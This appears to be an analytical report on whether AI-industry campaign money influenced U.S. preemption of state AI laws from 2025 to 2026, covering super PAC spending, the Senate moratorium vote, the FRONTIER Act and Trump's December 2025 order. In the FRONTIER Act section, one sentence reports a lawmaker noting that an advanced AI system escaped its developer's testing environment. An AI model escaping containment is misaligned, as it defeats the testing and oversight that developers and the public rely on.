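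The totals could also obscure a change in what the bills cover. They include bills on subjects such as sexual deepfakes, which matter less to the super PACs' donors than rules for advanced models. Introducing a bill also requires little of a legislator. A more useful count would cover only bills that put duties on developers of advanced models, and track who sponsored each one, who withdrew and how the text changed. It would need to start well before August 2025, because legislators were already killing and reworking AI bills in May 2025 under pressure from business groups, governors and Republicans in Washington, according to Pluribus News' *AI regulation faces mounting hurdles*.

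Carson told CNBC in July 2026 that he had seen more AI bills in Congress, and more discussion of them, as concern grew about powerful models. By September, members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). That month, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) also found lawmakers more willing to regulate.

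All this is evidence against the idea that the threat of spending deterred lawmakers in general. But growing public concern might have produced even more bills without the super PACs. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported in late September that Congress was unlikely to pass any major AI law before the midterms. That isn't evidence of deterrence, because Congress often fails to act on issues where no one is threatening to spend.

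### How voters react to AI money

AI money can deter lawmakers only if they expect it to lose them votes, but it could instead lose votes for the candidates it supports. *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* (Landymore, 2026) describes a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio by Guardrails Action, an advocacy group linked to the super PAC Guardrails Alliance. Three quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who had accepted a donation from an AI super PAC. A quarter said they would switch parties to support a candidate who took a strong stance against AI companies and data centres.

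These answers probably exaggerate what voters would do. The group campaigns against AI money, and the survey drew attention to something many voters never learn about a candidate. Super PACs cannot donate to candidates, so voters typically see an advertisement from a committee with a name unrelated to AI, such as Think Big. If a quarter of voters switched in the same direction, the margin would move by 50 points. In New York and New Hampshire, it moved by only nine to eleven points in November, for all reasons combined. A better test would be to show randomly chosen voters the same advertisement with and without information about who paid for it.

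Some candidates who campaigned against the money did well. Fiefia spent months attacking AI super PACs and won his June primary for the Utah Senate, which led Axios to conclude that challenging the industry "isn't proving politically toxic". But he had not attracted the same industry attention as Bores, so his win is weak evidence that a candidate can survive an $8 million attack. He also received $10,000 from Encode AI, which supports AI safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*.

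In Manhattan, the attacks gave Bores publicity. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* judged as early as November 2025 that becoming the industry's first target had boosted his campaign, and NPR thought the many messages had mainly raised his profile. Wimbish reports in The American Prospect that Guardrails Alliance spent $250,000 on its first advertisements, which highlighted how much AI billionaires wanted to stop him. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, launched a website to track Leading the Future's spending (*New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending*, 2026). The industry's opponents clearly believed that its money put voters off, but their choice of message doesn't prove that it did.

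### Why Brockman and Altman pulled back

The super PAC Leading the Future told the New York Times in February 2026 that Greg and Anna Brockman's second $25 million would arrive by the end of March. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the money never came. In June, OpenAI said in a blog post that no outside political group spoke for it. Ten days later, Brockman wrote to staff that he felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He said he and his wife had no plans to give more. The decision did not become public until 30 September.

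Pressure from staff probably explains much of this retreat. Employees had criticised the gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation, and in July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) also attributes the decision to employees. Brockman's message is direct evidence that the trouble inside OpenAI weighed on him.

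The defeats in November cannot have caused Brockman's decision to retreat, and the New York primary on 23 June probably didn't either. Lovely reports that an OpenAI executive showed staff the blog post on 1 June. If the company published it soon afterwards, Brockman wrote his message before the primary. His decision is therefore weak evidence about whether the super PAC was working.

In early October, Altman said the spending was clearly not working, according to *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), a Russian translation of a Politico report. He also said that putting money into politics would not make the public feel better about AI, and that he no longer gave to any candidate, according to *Sam Altman专访* (2026), Huxiu's Chinese digest of the interview. *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* (Dayen, 2026) reports that even the industry's biggest tycoons were holding back because their money might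 hurt candidates more than it helped.

These doubts mostly concern voters. A super PAC could fail to make AI popular and still frighten legislators, particularly those facing low-turnout primaries. Andreessen and Horowitz had paid their full $50 million, and the network can still use its unspent $20 million as a threat before the next election.

### Looking for deterrence that nobody admits

A lawmaker threatened with campaign spending may abandon an idea before anyone outside the office hears of it. Direct evidence of the threat's effect might be an aide's memo weighing the risk that a super PAC would spend against the lawmaker, a draft bill that changed after a call from the super PAC, or an account from a lawmaker who has since retired.

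The absence of public admissions is only weak evidence that no one was deterred. Suppose AI super PACs had deterred 20 lawmakers, and each had a 2% chance of admitting it publicly. The chance that none would admit it is 0.98^20, or about 67%. If they had deterred 200 lawmakers, the chance would be below 2%. With these invented numbers, the lack of admissions is good evidence that fewer than 200 lawmakers were deterred, but it is consistent with 20.

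Comparing states could reveal deterrence even if no lawmaker admits to it. Leading the Future announced it would begin in California, Illinois, New York and Ohio, according to Jenkins. A researcher could count the sponsors of strict AI bills in those four states and elsewhere, before and after August 2025. If the number fell by 25% in the four states and by 5% elsewhere, the difference might be due to the threat of spending. But California and New York passed major AI laws in 2025, so their legislators had less reason to introduce new ones.

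Comparing retiring lawmakers with similar colleagues in the same legislature who face re-election would largely avoid this problem, because a super PAC can't threaten a retiring member's seat. If the retiring members kept sponsoring strict bills while the others stopped, that would be comparative evidence of deterrence. Nobody appears to have published either comparison, so the claim that AI super PACs deterred lawmakers rates no higher than "timing only".

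The 2026 results offer another test. If fear of the super PACs had held members of Congress back, the super PACs' defeats should embolden the members who had the most reason to be afraid. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that members formed a bipartisan AI caucus after the midterms. But it also cites a poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, and that public support would be reason enough to join the caucus.

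## Tracing money through the fight in Congress over state AI laws

Between May 2025 and July 2026, members of Congress made four main attempts to stop states from regulating AI or to limit how they could. None had become law by early December 2026. The table lists each attempt with the large disclosed gifts that AI donors had made to the two election networks by the time of that attempt.

| Attempt | Effect on state AI laws | Duration | Gifts to the networks by then | Outcome |
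|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, May–July 2025 | A ban in the House version, a condition on broadband money in the Senate version | 10 years | None | The House passed it; the Senate struck it, 99–1 |
| Defence bill, November 2025 | A ban on enforcement | Not published | $50 million to Leading the Future | Congress left it out |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Preemption of laws on developing AI models | 3 years | $76 million to Leading the Future, $21 million to Public First | The sponsors rewrote it |
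| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Preemption of developers' duties on catastrophic risk | No end date | $76 million to Leading the Future, at least $23 million to Public First | Still in committee in September |

### The case for a single national rule

In July 2025, states had nearly 100 AI laws in force and were considering nearly 1,000 more, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Supporters of preemption argue that a company selling one model nationwide can't sensibly follow dozens of different rules, and that the effort slows American firms in their race with China. Trump wrote in November 2025 that the country must have "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes".

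The sponsors of the 2026 bills rely less on arguments for light regulation. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, argues that the federal government is better placed to run safety audits of the most powerful models, and that state attorneys general should help enforce the federal rules. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the risks from these models "a four-alarm fire" and wanted a bill that could pass.

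Opponents reply that Congress might remove the state rules without adequately replacing them. This objection was stronger in 2025, when the moratorium included no federal safety rules, than in 2026, when both bills included some.

Lawmakers cannot have gotten the "patchwork" argument from Leading the Future's advertisements, because supporters of the 2025 moratorium were already making it before the network existed, as Sentinel Colorado (2025) reported. The network did use the word in an advertisement against Alex Bores, and it also appears in Trump's post and in the sponsors' announcement of the FRONTIER Act, which can make it look as if officials took it from donors.

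### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Senate Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass by simple majority but excludes provisions that are mainly about other policy. Senate Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. Inside Privacy explains that a state would have had to observe a "temporary pause" on its AI rules to stay eligible for additional broadband funding. The Senate parliamentarian accepted this version.

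Senators disagreed about how much money was at risk. The text that Cruz's committee released on 5 June attached the condition to $500 million in new funds, according to Reason. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that revised language still put the whole $42 billion programme at risk.

State officials from both parties objected. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, which gives Cantwell's account, lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents, along with groups from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, formerly Trump's press secretary, led the Republican governors.

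Cruz tried to save the moratorium by negotiating with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect state laws on children and musicians. They agreed to cut the pause to five years and exempt some of those laws. According to Sentinel Colorado, critics thought the exemptions were weaker than they looked, because a state could still lose out if its law placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn withdrew from the deal, citing problems with its language, and joined Cantwell in an amendment to delete the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment after 4 a.m. on 1 July, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting against it.

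Cruz said that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" and that it would have passed easily if Blackburn had stayed with it. He blamed "outside interests", including the Chinese government, Governor Gavin Newsom of California and a teachers' union leader, but did not mention the Republican governors.

Opposition from governors explains the moratorium's removal much better than campaign contributions do. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed the moratorium, four Republican senators were enough to remove it, and opposition from 17 Republican governors had made that vote politically safer for them. Axios (2025) reported that Republican opponents valued their own states' AI laws and disliked the threat to broadband grants. The governors and attorneys general were also defending their own powers, so they had a reason to object regardless of campaign contributions.

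Anthropic made its first gift to Public First's nonprofit in early 2026, at least six months after the vote, so Public First cannot take credit for the defeat either.

### What earlier gifts could explain

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, too late to explain the moratorium, so any financial explanation must rest on earlier contributions. The inaugural gifts and the $7 million from Andreessen and Horowitz went to Trump's side, but the moratorium originated in the House. To show that the gifts led to the moratorium, someone would need evidence that Trump or his staff asked House Republicans to include it because of the donors.

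Contributions to individual lawmakers are easier to compare with their actions. Five of the Republicans Sam Altman gave to directly in 2024 and 2025 played a visible part in this fight or had a vote in the Senate.

| Member | Altman's contribution | Conduct on preemption in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Ted Cruz | $3,300 in October 2024 | Led the Senate effort, then voted to strike the moratorium |
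| Senator Marsha Blackburn | $3,300 in October 2024 | Co-sponsored the amendment that struck it |
| Senator Thom Tillis | Legal maximum, 2025 | Cast the only vote to keep it |
| Senator Mike Rounds | Legal maximum, 2025 | Voted to strike it |
| Representative Brett Guthrie | Legal maximum, 2025 | Promised after the defeat to keep working for preemption |

Cruz and Blackburn offer the most useful comparison. They belong to the same party, and Altman gave them the same amount in the same month, long before the vote. Cruz became the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, while Blackburn was responsible for its defeat. Altman's contributions don't explain that difference. The music industry in Blackburn's home state of Tennessee is a more obvious possible explanation.

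Tillis's vote is weak evidence that Altman's contributions influenced senators. Tillis was the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium, and he is one of the four in the table. If the dissenter had been a random senator, the chance of it being one of those four would have been only 4%. But this calculation rests on one vote, and the list of Altman's recipients may be incomplete. Altman could also have given to Tillis after 1 July, since the published account dates the contribution only to 2025. And Tillis had announced two days before the vote that he would not run again, so he had little reason to please campaign donors.

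A larger study of the Senate vote would have the same problem. Because 99 senators voted the same way, there were almost no differences in their votes for contributions to explain. Even Cruz voted to delete his own provision. The more important division was over the compromise, which the Senate never voted on. A researcher would need private vote counts or later interviews to learn which senators had been ready to support it.

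The only evidence that AI donors got the moratorium into the House bill is therefore timing. The Senate's decision is evidence against their influence, since several senators who had received AI money voted against what the industry wanted.

The industry's defeat may have caused some of the later giving. Leading the Future launched the following month, with preemption among its main aims. Its founders could already have been planning it, but the timing is at least as consistent with donors reacting to the defeat as with donations producing a favorable policy.

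### Public Citizen's $1.1 billion

The largest published figure for the money behind preemption comes from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. *Robo-Trump* (Claypool, 2025) counts more than $1.1 billion in "influence spending" during and after the 2024 elections and calls money an "undeniable factor" in the technology industry's power. The study combines data from OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, with inaugural records and news reports of pledges. It was published after the second attempt at preemption began and before Trump signed his executive order on state AI laws in December 2025.

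| Part of the total | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Political spending by executives and investors | $764.5 million | $351 million from Elon Musk; pledges not yet paid; large gifts to Democrats |
| Federal lobbying, first three quarters of 2025 | $314 million | Lobbying on every subject, by companies as varied as eBay and Samsung |
| Trump's inauguration and the White House ballroom | $48.6 million | $22 million that Google agreed to pay to settle a lawsuit by Trump |

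The arithmetic is correct, but the total measures the technology industry's political spending in general. Musk and Jeffrey Yass, an investor in TikTok's owner ByteDance, account for $467 million of it, or 61% of the political spending. Both had many reasons to back Republicans besides state AI laws. The total also includes contributions from Democratic donors such as Reid Hoffman, whose money mostly went to the party that voted unanimously to strike the moratorium, and a $50,000 inaugural gift from Anthropic, which funds the network that wants stronger safeguards.

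Donors to Leading the Future are a closer match for the preemption effort. Andreessen, the Horowitzes, Greg Brockman, the Conways and the firm Andreessen Horowitz account for $194.2 million, about a quarter of the political spending. This total still overstates the relevant money because it includes $50 million for Brockman, of which he and his wife paid only half, and probably much of what Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave to cryptocurrency super PACs in 2024.

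Claypool does not compare the receipts of preemption's supporters and opponents, or examine their positions before the contributions, so the study can't show that the money changed anyone's position. Its total is also hard to reconcile with the result, since the industry had just lost 99 to 1 in the Senate. Public Citizen also takes a side in the dispute. Its *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) called the next proposal "disastrous" and said Big Tech was celebrating it. Readers can check the figures, so the group's position is no reason to distrust them, but what it chose to include in the total deserves careful scrutiny.

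The study is most useful as a list of donors to investigate. Its only evidence that contributions caused the effort to preempt state AI laws is their timing.

### The attempt to use the defence bill

Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said after the Senate vote that he would keep working on preemption. In November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said Republican leaders were looking for support to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the defence bill. Because Congress passes that bill every year, members often attach unrelated measures that might not pass on their own.

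Trump endorsed the idea the next day. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that he also suggested a separate bill, and that his administration was drafting an executive order in case Congress did not act. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the proposal "a poison pill". Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, doubted it would succeed and noted that neither the Senate majority leader nor the Speaker had campaigned for it. Congress passed the defence bill without the ban.

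By then Leading the Future had received $50 million, and its donors had publicly pledged about twice that. This was the first real test of whether the network could help pass a preemption law. The attempt failed, even though the president and House leaders supported it and the language was to be included in a bill that Congress was sure to pass. But the network was only three months old and had not yet spent heavily against anyone, so lawmakers had less reason to fear it than they would have after the New York primary.

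Scalise's effort also shouldn't be credited to the network. House Republicans had passed a harsher ban in May, before Leading the Future had any money, and the fact that they already held their November position is evidence against influence. The money might still have encouraged them to try again so soon, or to choose the defence bill, but only records of their conversations with donors could establish that.

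The White House released a softer version in March 2026. According to Biometric Update, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" while leaving the states some of their authority. Senate Republicans released their own framework at about the same time.

### The June 2026 draft

The next attempt was a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on 4 June 2026. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them.

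The draft would have blocked states from specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years. In return, it would have required the largest developers to publish and follow plans for handling catastrophic risks, and to submit to outside audits. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft would still have let states apply general laws, such as those on civil rights and privacy, and regulate how people and companies use AI.

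According to Trahan's office, the draft would "federalize" safety laws in California, New York and Illinois by applying similar duties nationwide, and would preempt other state laws outright, such as a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. But Roll Call points out that the text doesn't distinguish between the two groups. A legislature that wanted to strengthen a "federalized" law would have been as constrained as one whose law had been preempted outright.

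House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* also found opposition within industry, which is hard to reconcile with Public Citizen's claim that Big Tech was celebrating. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, judged the draft the best federal proposal so far but said Congress should not pass it as written. The institute wanted narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

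Donors on the safety side were linked to the opposition. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, launched advertisements in Massachusetts that week urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. ARI's president, Brad Carson, also runs Public First's Democratic super PAC. Carson said the draft turned "the current floor on state AI legislation" into "a federal ceiling". Advertisements about a bill rather than an election seldom appear in searches for election spending.

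### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the same six members introduced a narrower bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) preempts state duties on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure of how they handle catastrophic risks
- outside audits of that work
- reports of safety incidents to government

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. States could still regulate the use of AI, protect children, and set rules for their own agencies' purchases. The bill's preemption has no end date, unlike the June draft's.

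The federal duties rise with a developer's size. A company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and earned more than $50 million, must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor each year. A company that has spent $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion must also pay a licensed organisation to assess whether its safeguards are adequate. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that broke such an order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

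*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, gives the sponsors' reasons for the bill. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said advice from researchers and civil society had improved it. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed out that an advanced AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment that week.

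In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson welcomed the changes but listed several faults in the bill. One is that it would block state duties as soon as it became law but give large developers up to a year to publish their frameworks. Carson also expects the market for independent assessors to take years to develop. Some of the bill's supporters share this worry about timing. In an endorsement collected by Capitol Releases, one supporter asks Congress to leave state laws in force until the federal replacements are ready.

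Carson also fears that courts could read the preemption too broadly, and the bill's text gives some grounds for this. The main federal duties apply to companies that spend heavily and whose models took more than 10^26 calculations to train, but the preemption covers anyone who builds an AI model. If a small company trained a medical model with a tenth of that computing power, the federal reporting rules would not apply to it. Yet a state might be unable to make it report a "material failure of a safety mitigation", because the bill lists such reports among the subjects closed to the states. To defend such a requirement, the state would cite the exception for laws on AI's use.

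### Who changed the text

Between June and July the preemption became narrower but permanent. Both networks had money by then, but only the timing supports crediting Public First's side with the narrowing or Leading the Future's side with the permanence.

The narrower scope has a better-documented explanation. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft because its preemption would have blocked even modest state transparency rules. According to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the sponsors responded by limiting the preemption to catastrophic risk, and won the group's support in August. Trahan's office has an obvious motive to credit good advice and leave out hostile advertising, so its account doesn't rule out that ARI's campaign helped. But ARI was also unhappy that the preemption had no end date,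 which suggests the sponsors weren't simply giving in to it.

Nobody has given a similar account of why the three-year limit disappeared. Trahan's office had praised it in June as a way of "forcing Congress to remain engaged". The sponsors may have given up the limit in exchange for the narrower scope. A company or Republican colleague losing protection against most state rules might have wanted permanent protection against the rest. Successive drafts and companies' comments would show whether a donor asked for the change.

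The proposals moved away from what donors who favour light regulation would presumably want, even as their spending grew. The House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, with no federal safety rules attached, before Leading the Future had any money. By the time the network had raised $76 million, the leading bill included audits, incident reports and a federal power to shut models down. The spending may still have had an effect, since the sponsors might have proposed something stricter without it. But Democratic votes, public concern and a run of AI incidents all pushed towards stricter rules, and they are enough to explain the change.

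Comparing the six sponsors with similar members would be a fairer test than looking at their votes. A researcher could match each sponsor with colleagues from the same party who had similar seats and similar earlier positions on AI, then compare contributions from AI employees and spending by both networks before June 2026. Six sponsors are too few for a precise answer, but if AI donors had backed all six and hardly any of the matched colleagues, the difference would need explaining.

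### Where matters stood in December 2026

In September, LegiScan's bill-tracking page *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as H.R. 9925, pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. News From The States wrote that, with the midterms approaching, Congress might at most pass a fairly weak measure on AI's electricity costs.

In November, attention turned to proposals that would set a federal minimum and let states keep stronger laws. If Congress required an audit every two years and California required one every year, companies in California would still need the annual audit. This approach would meet Carson's main objection, but supporters of a single rule would lose most of what they want, because companies would again have to follow different requirements in different states.

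The elections made this approach more likely to succeed. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms, though a federal standard is also possible. Trump can still veto a bill that leaves strict state laws in place, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January unless both chambers pass it first. If it lapses, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, and the committee that received it in July would have a Democratic chair in place of Guthrie.

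## Tracing gifts to Trump to the White House's AI decisions

In December 2025, after Congress had twice declined to block state AI laws, Trump moved against them by executive order. By then, AI companies, executives and investors had given large sums to his inauguration, his super PAC and his White House ballroom. The Campaign Legal Center argues that this money produced clear "returns" in policy influence. To test that claim, we need to know which gifts came before which decisions, which policies Trump already wanted, and how he treated companies that gave little.

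### Who gave to Trump, and how much

Elon Musk gave far more than anyone else. The Campaign Legal Center's *Trump’s Corrupt Transactions* (2025), which tracks donors and favours, puts his spending for Trump's 2024 campaign at almost $300 million, mostly through his own super PAC, America PAC. Claypool's figure of $351 million also covers spending after the election. In June 2025, weeks after a public quarrel with Trump, Musk gave MAGA Inc. $5 million.

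Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, gave $45 million to a nonprofit that supported Trump in 2024 and does not disclose its donors. The public learned of the gift only in June 2026, from the *Wall Street Journal*, so other gifts of this kind may still be secret.

Most of the inaugural amounts below come from Massoglia. Perplexity's comes from GZERO Media's *AI companies splash the cash around for Trump's inauguration fund*, and Apple chief executive Tim Cook's comes from the Consumer Federation of America (2025). The ballroom amounts come from a donor list that the *Washington Post* obtained in October 2026, as summarised in Tech Oversight Project's *BOMBSHELL DOCS* (2026). The table leaves out Nvidia, whose gifts matter mainly for chip exports.

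| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | America PAC and other groups supporting Trump | Almost $300 million | 2024 campaign |
| Elon Musk | MAGA Inc. | $5 million | June 2025 |
| Larry Ellison | Nondisclosing nonprofit | $45 million | 2024 campaign |
| Sam Altman, Google, Meta, Perplexity, Tim Cook | Inaugural committee | $1 million each | Around the January 2025 inauguration |
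| Amazon | Inaugural committee | $1 million, plus nearly $900,000 in services | Same period |
| Microsoft | Inaugural committee | $750,000 | Same period |
| Anthropic | Inaugural committee | $50,000 | Same period |
| Tools for Humanity, another company Altman co-founded | MAGA Inc. | $5 million | A week before the inauguration |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | MAGA Inc. | $12 million, in two equal rounds | Early 2025 and March 2026 |
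| Alexander Karp, chief executive of Palantir | MAGA Inc. | At least $1 million | Late 2024 or 2025 |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc. | $25 million, half from each | 12 September 2025 |
| A PAC funded by David and Jacqueline Sacks | MAGA Inc. | $1 million | 2 June 2026 |
| Apple | Ballroom | $25 million | After July 2025 |
| Google | Ballroom | $22 million, from settling a lawsuit by Trump | After July 2025 |
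| Microsoft, Palantir | Ballroom | $10 million each | After July 2025 |
| Amazon, Meta, Cisco, ServiceNow | Ballroom | $5 million each | After July 2025 |
| Salesforce and its chief executive, Marc Benioff | Ballroom | $3 million | After July 2025 |

The inaugural gifts in the table total about $7.7 million, or roughly 3% of the $245 million fund reported in the Brennan Center's *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026). AI money made up a larger share of the ballroom funding. Technology companies and executives committed more than $126 million of $333 million, and donors from all industries who asked to stay anonymous supplied at least $77 million. *Banquet of Greed*, by Weissman, Tanglis and colleagues, reports that the White House's own donor list had 36 names. Many of the ballroom figures are commitments, so some of the money may not have arrived.

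Trump has called MAGA Inc.'s funds "my money that I control", according to *How MAGA Inc. raised so much money* (Crosby and Sims, 2026). A donor could therefore expect him to treat a contribution as a personal favour.

Some of these donors may have been under pressure to give, a concern that Bishop (2026) notes in *Leaked list shows what Microsoft, Amazon and other tech giants are giving*. Google's ballroom money came from settling a lawsuit that Trump had brought over his suspension from YouTube, and Meta paid $25 million to settle a similar suit. If a company gave out of fear and avoided harm as a result, there would be no visible favour to find.

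Musk's spending could also have affected AI policy by helping elect Trump. If it did, it affected every later White House decision on AI, including ones Musk never asked for. Showing this would require evidence about the 2024 vote, not just the dates of gifts and decisions.

### What donors got in access

Trump's fundraisers set prices for meeting him. According to the Campaign Legal Center, a $1 million gift to the inaugural fund brought an invitation to a candlelight dinner with Trump and Vance, and some dinners for his political committees cost more than $1 million a plate. In October 2025 he hosted a White House dinner for donors who had given or pledged at least $2.5 million for the ballroom. Because the invitations depended on the money, they are direct evidence that gifts bought this kind of access.

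Donors were open about wanting a good relationship with the Trump administration. Perplexity's chief business officer, for example, said the company hoped to "be a good partner to the administration", GZERO Media reported.

It is harder to show that gifts secured private meetings or official announcements. On 21 January 2025, Trump unveiled Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank to build data centres. Altman and Ellison had both given by then. But SoftBank was part of the same announcement, and as a foreign company it could not legally have given its own money to the inaugural fund. A president also has an obvious reason to appear beside companies promising that much investment, so the claim that gifts secured the announcement rates as "timing only".

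Lobbyists could also have arranged some of the access. CBS News found that ballroom donors shared lobbying firms with close ties to Trump. Apple and Palantir both used Miller Strategies, and Microsoft used the firm of Reince Priebus, Trump's former chief of staff.

### The repeal of Biden's order and the AI Action Plan

On his first day back in office, Trump repealed Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump had promised the repeal at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, six months before the fundraiser at which David Sacks, a venture capitalist, raised an estimated $12 million for him, and a year before the inaugural gifts. The Republican platform repeated the promise in July 2024. Massoglia presents the repeal as an early return on the industry's spending, but the timing of Trump's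 first promise is evidence against influence.

The AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 is harder to judge. It set out more than 90 federal actions, mostly to speed up AI development through deregulation, new infrastructure and exports. Massoglia finds that much of it echoes the industry's lobbyists and avoids the topics of AI safety and environmental harm.

The White House asked for suggestions for the plan in February 2025, and OpenSecrets reports that some donors, including Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Palantir, responded by the March deadline. But the request was public and drew more than 10,000 responses, including one from Anthropic. A researcher could test whether the gifts influenced the plan by checking whether it adopted donors' proposals more often than similar proposals from companies that gave nothing.

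The White House announced the ballroom on 31 July, eight days after it published the AI plan. Unless donors had promised the money before the project was public, the ballroom gifts cannot have affected the plan's text, though they could have been given as thanks. GoLocalProv's headline about the same research, *Trump Ballroom Donors Poised to Benefit from AI Plan They Helped Shape*, could suggest otherwise. The only evidence that the inaugural gifts and the early gifts to MAGA Inc. affected the plan is their timing.

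### What the December 2025 order does

Trump's order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, does not cancel any state law, because a president cannot do that alone. It tells federal agencies to put pressure on the states in several ways:

- The attorney general must create a task force to sue states over AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy.
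- The commerce secretary must list state laws he considers onerous, and states with such laws lose access to some federal broadband money.
- Other agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI that would override state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers.

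The order also asks White House advisers to draft a preemption bill. The bill must leave alone state laws on child safety, most state rules on data centres, and states' own purchases and use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the proposed bill, so they do not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, although such a suit would be politically awkward.

The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, and the White House released its recommendations to Congress in March. In April the department joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. The government was siding with Trump's largest donor, but the December order had already criticised the Colorado law, which also applied to many companies besides xAI. The claim that Musk's money brought the department into the case rates as "timing only".

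### The Brockmans' $25 million

Greg and Anna Brockman each gave MAGA Inc. $12.5 million on 12 September 2025. Their gifts were almost a quarter of the $102 million that Bloomberg Law's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) reports the group raised in the second half of that year. The date comes from the filing cited in *OpenAI exec becomes top Trump donor with $25 million gift*. Trump signed the order against state AI laws 90 days after the gifts. The public learned of them around New Year, three weeks after the signing.

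The couple also gave Leading the Future $25 million on 12 September, bringing their political donations that day to $50 million. The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, credits Brockman with giving at least $50 million to Leading the Future alone. That figure probably includes the half of the pledge that the couple never paid.

Brockman said his aim was to increase government support for AI. According to Gizmodo's summary of his *Wired* interview, he sees himself as an apolitical founder who wants the technology to benefit everyone. His matching gifts to a bipartisan AI group fit this account better than they fit a sudden enthusiasm for Trump. They also suggest that he hoped to affect policy, but they are not evidence that he succeeded.

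Critics infer more from the order of events. The Brennan Center lists the gift among those from donors who stood to benefit from Trump's policies, and notes that the industry favoured his position on AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc* adds that OpenAI would gain if federal rules replaced state ones. Raw Story's *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026) repeats "money in, regulations out", a blunter summary of the tech industry's giving by the news site The Lever.

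But Trump had taken his position at least seven weeks before the Brockmans' gift. He backed the moratorium in the budget bill and, according to Ted Cruz, the five-year compromise too. When he launched the Action Plan on 23 July, he called for a single federal standard in place of rules from 50 states. Under the plan, agencies were to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money.

The gift could still have affected the order's details. The July plan also said that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws, and it contained no task force to sue states. The order also put a condition on broadband money, but Cruz had already proposed one in June, so the task force is the clearest addition that a donor could have influenced.

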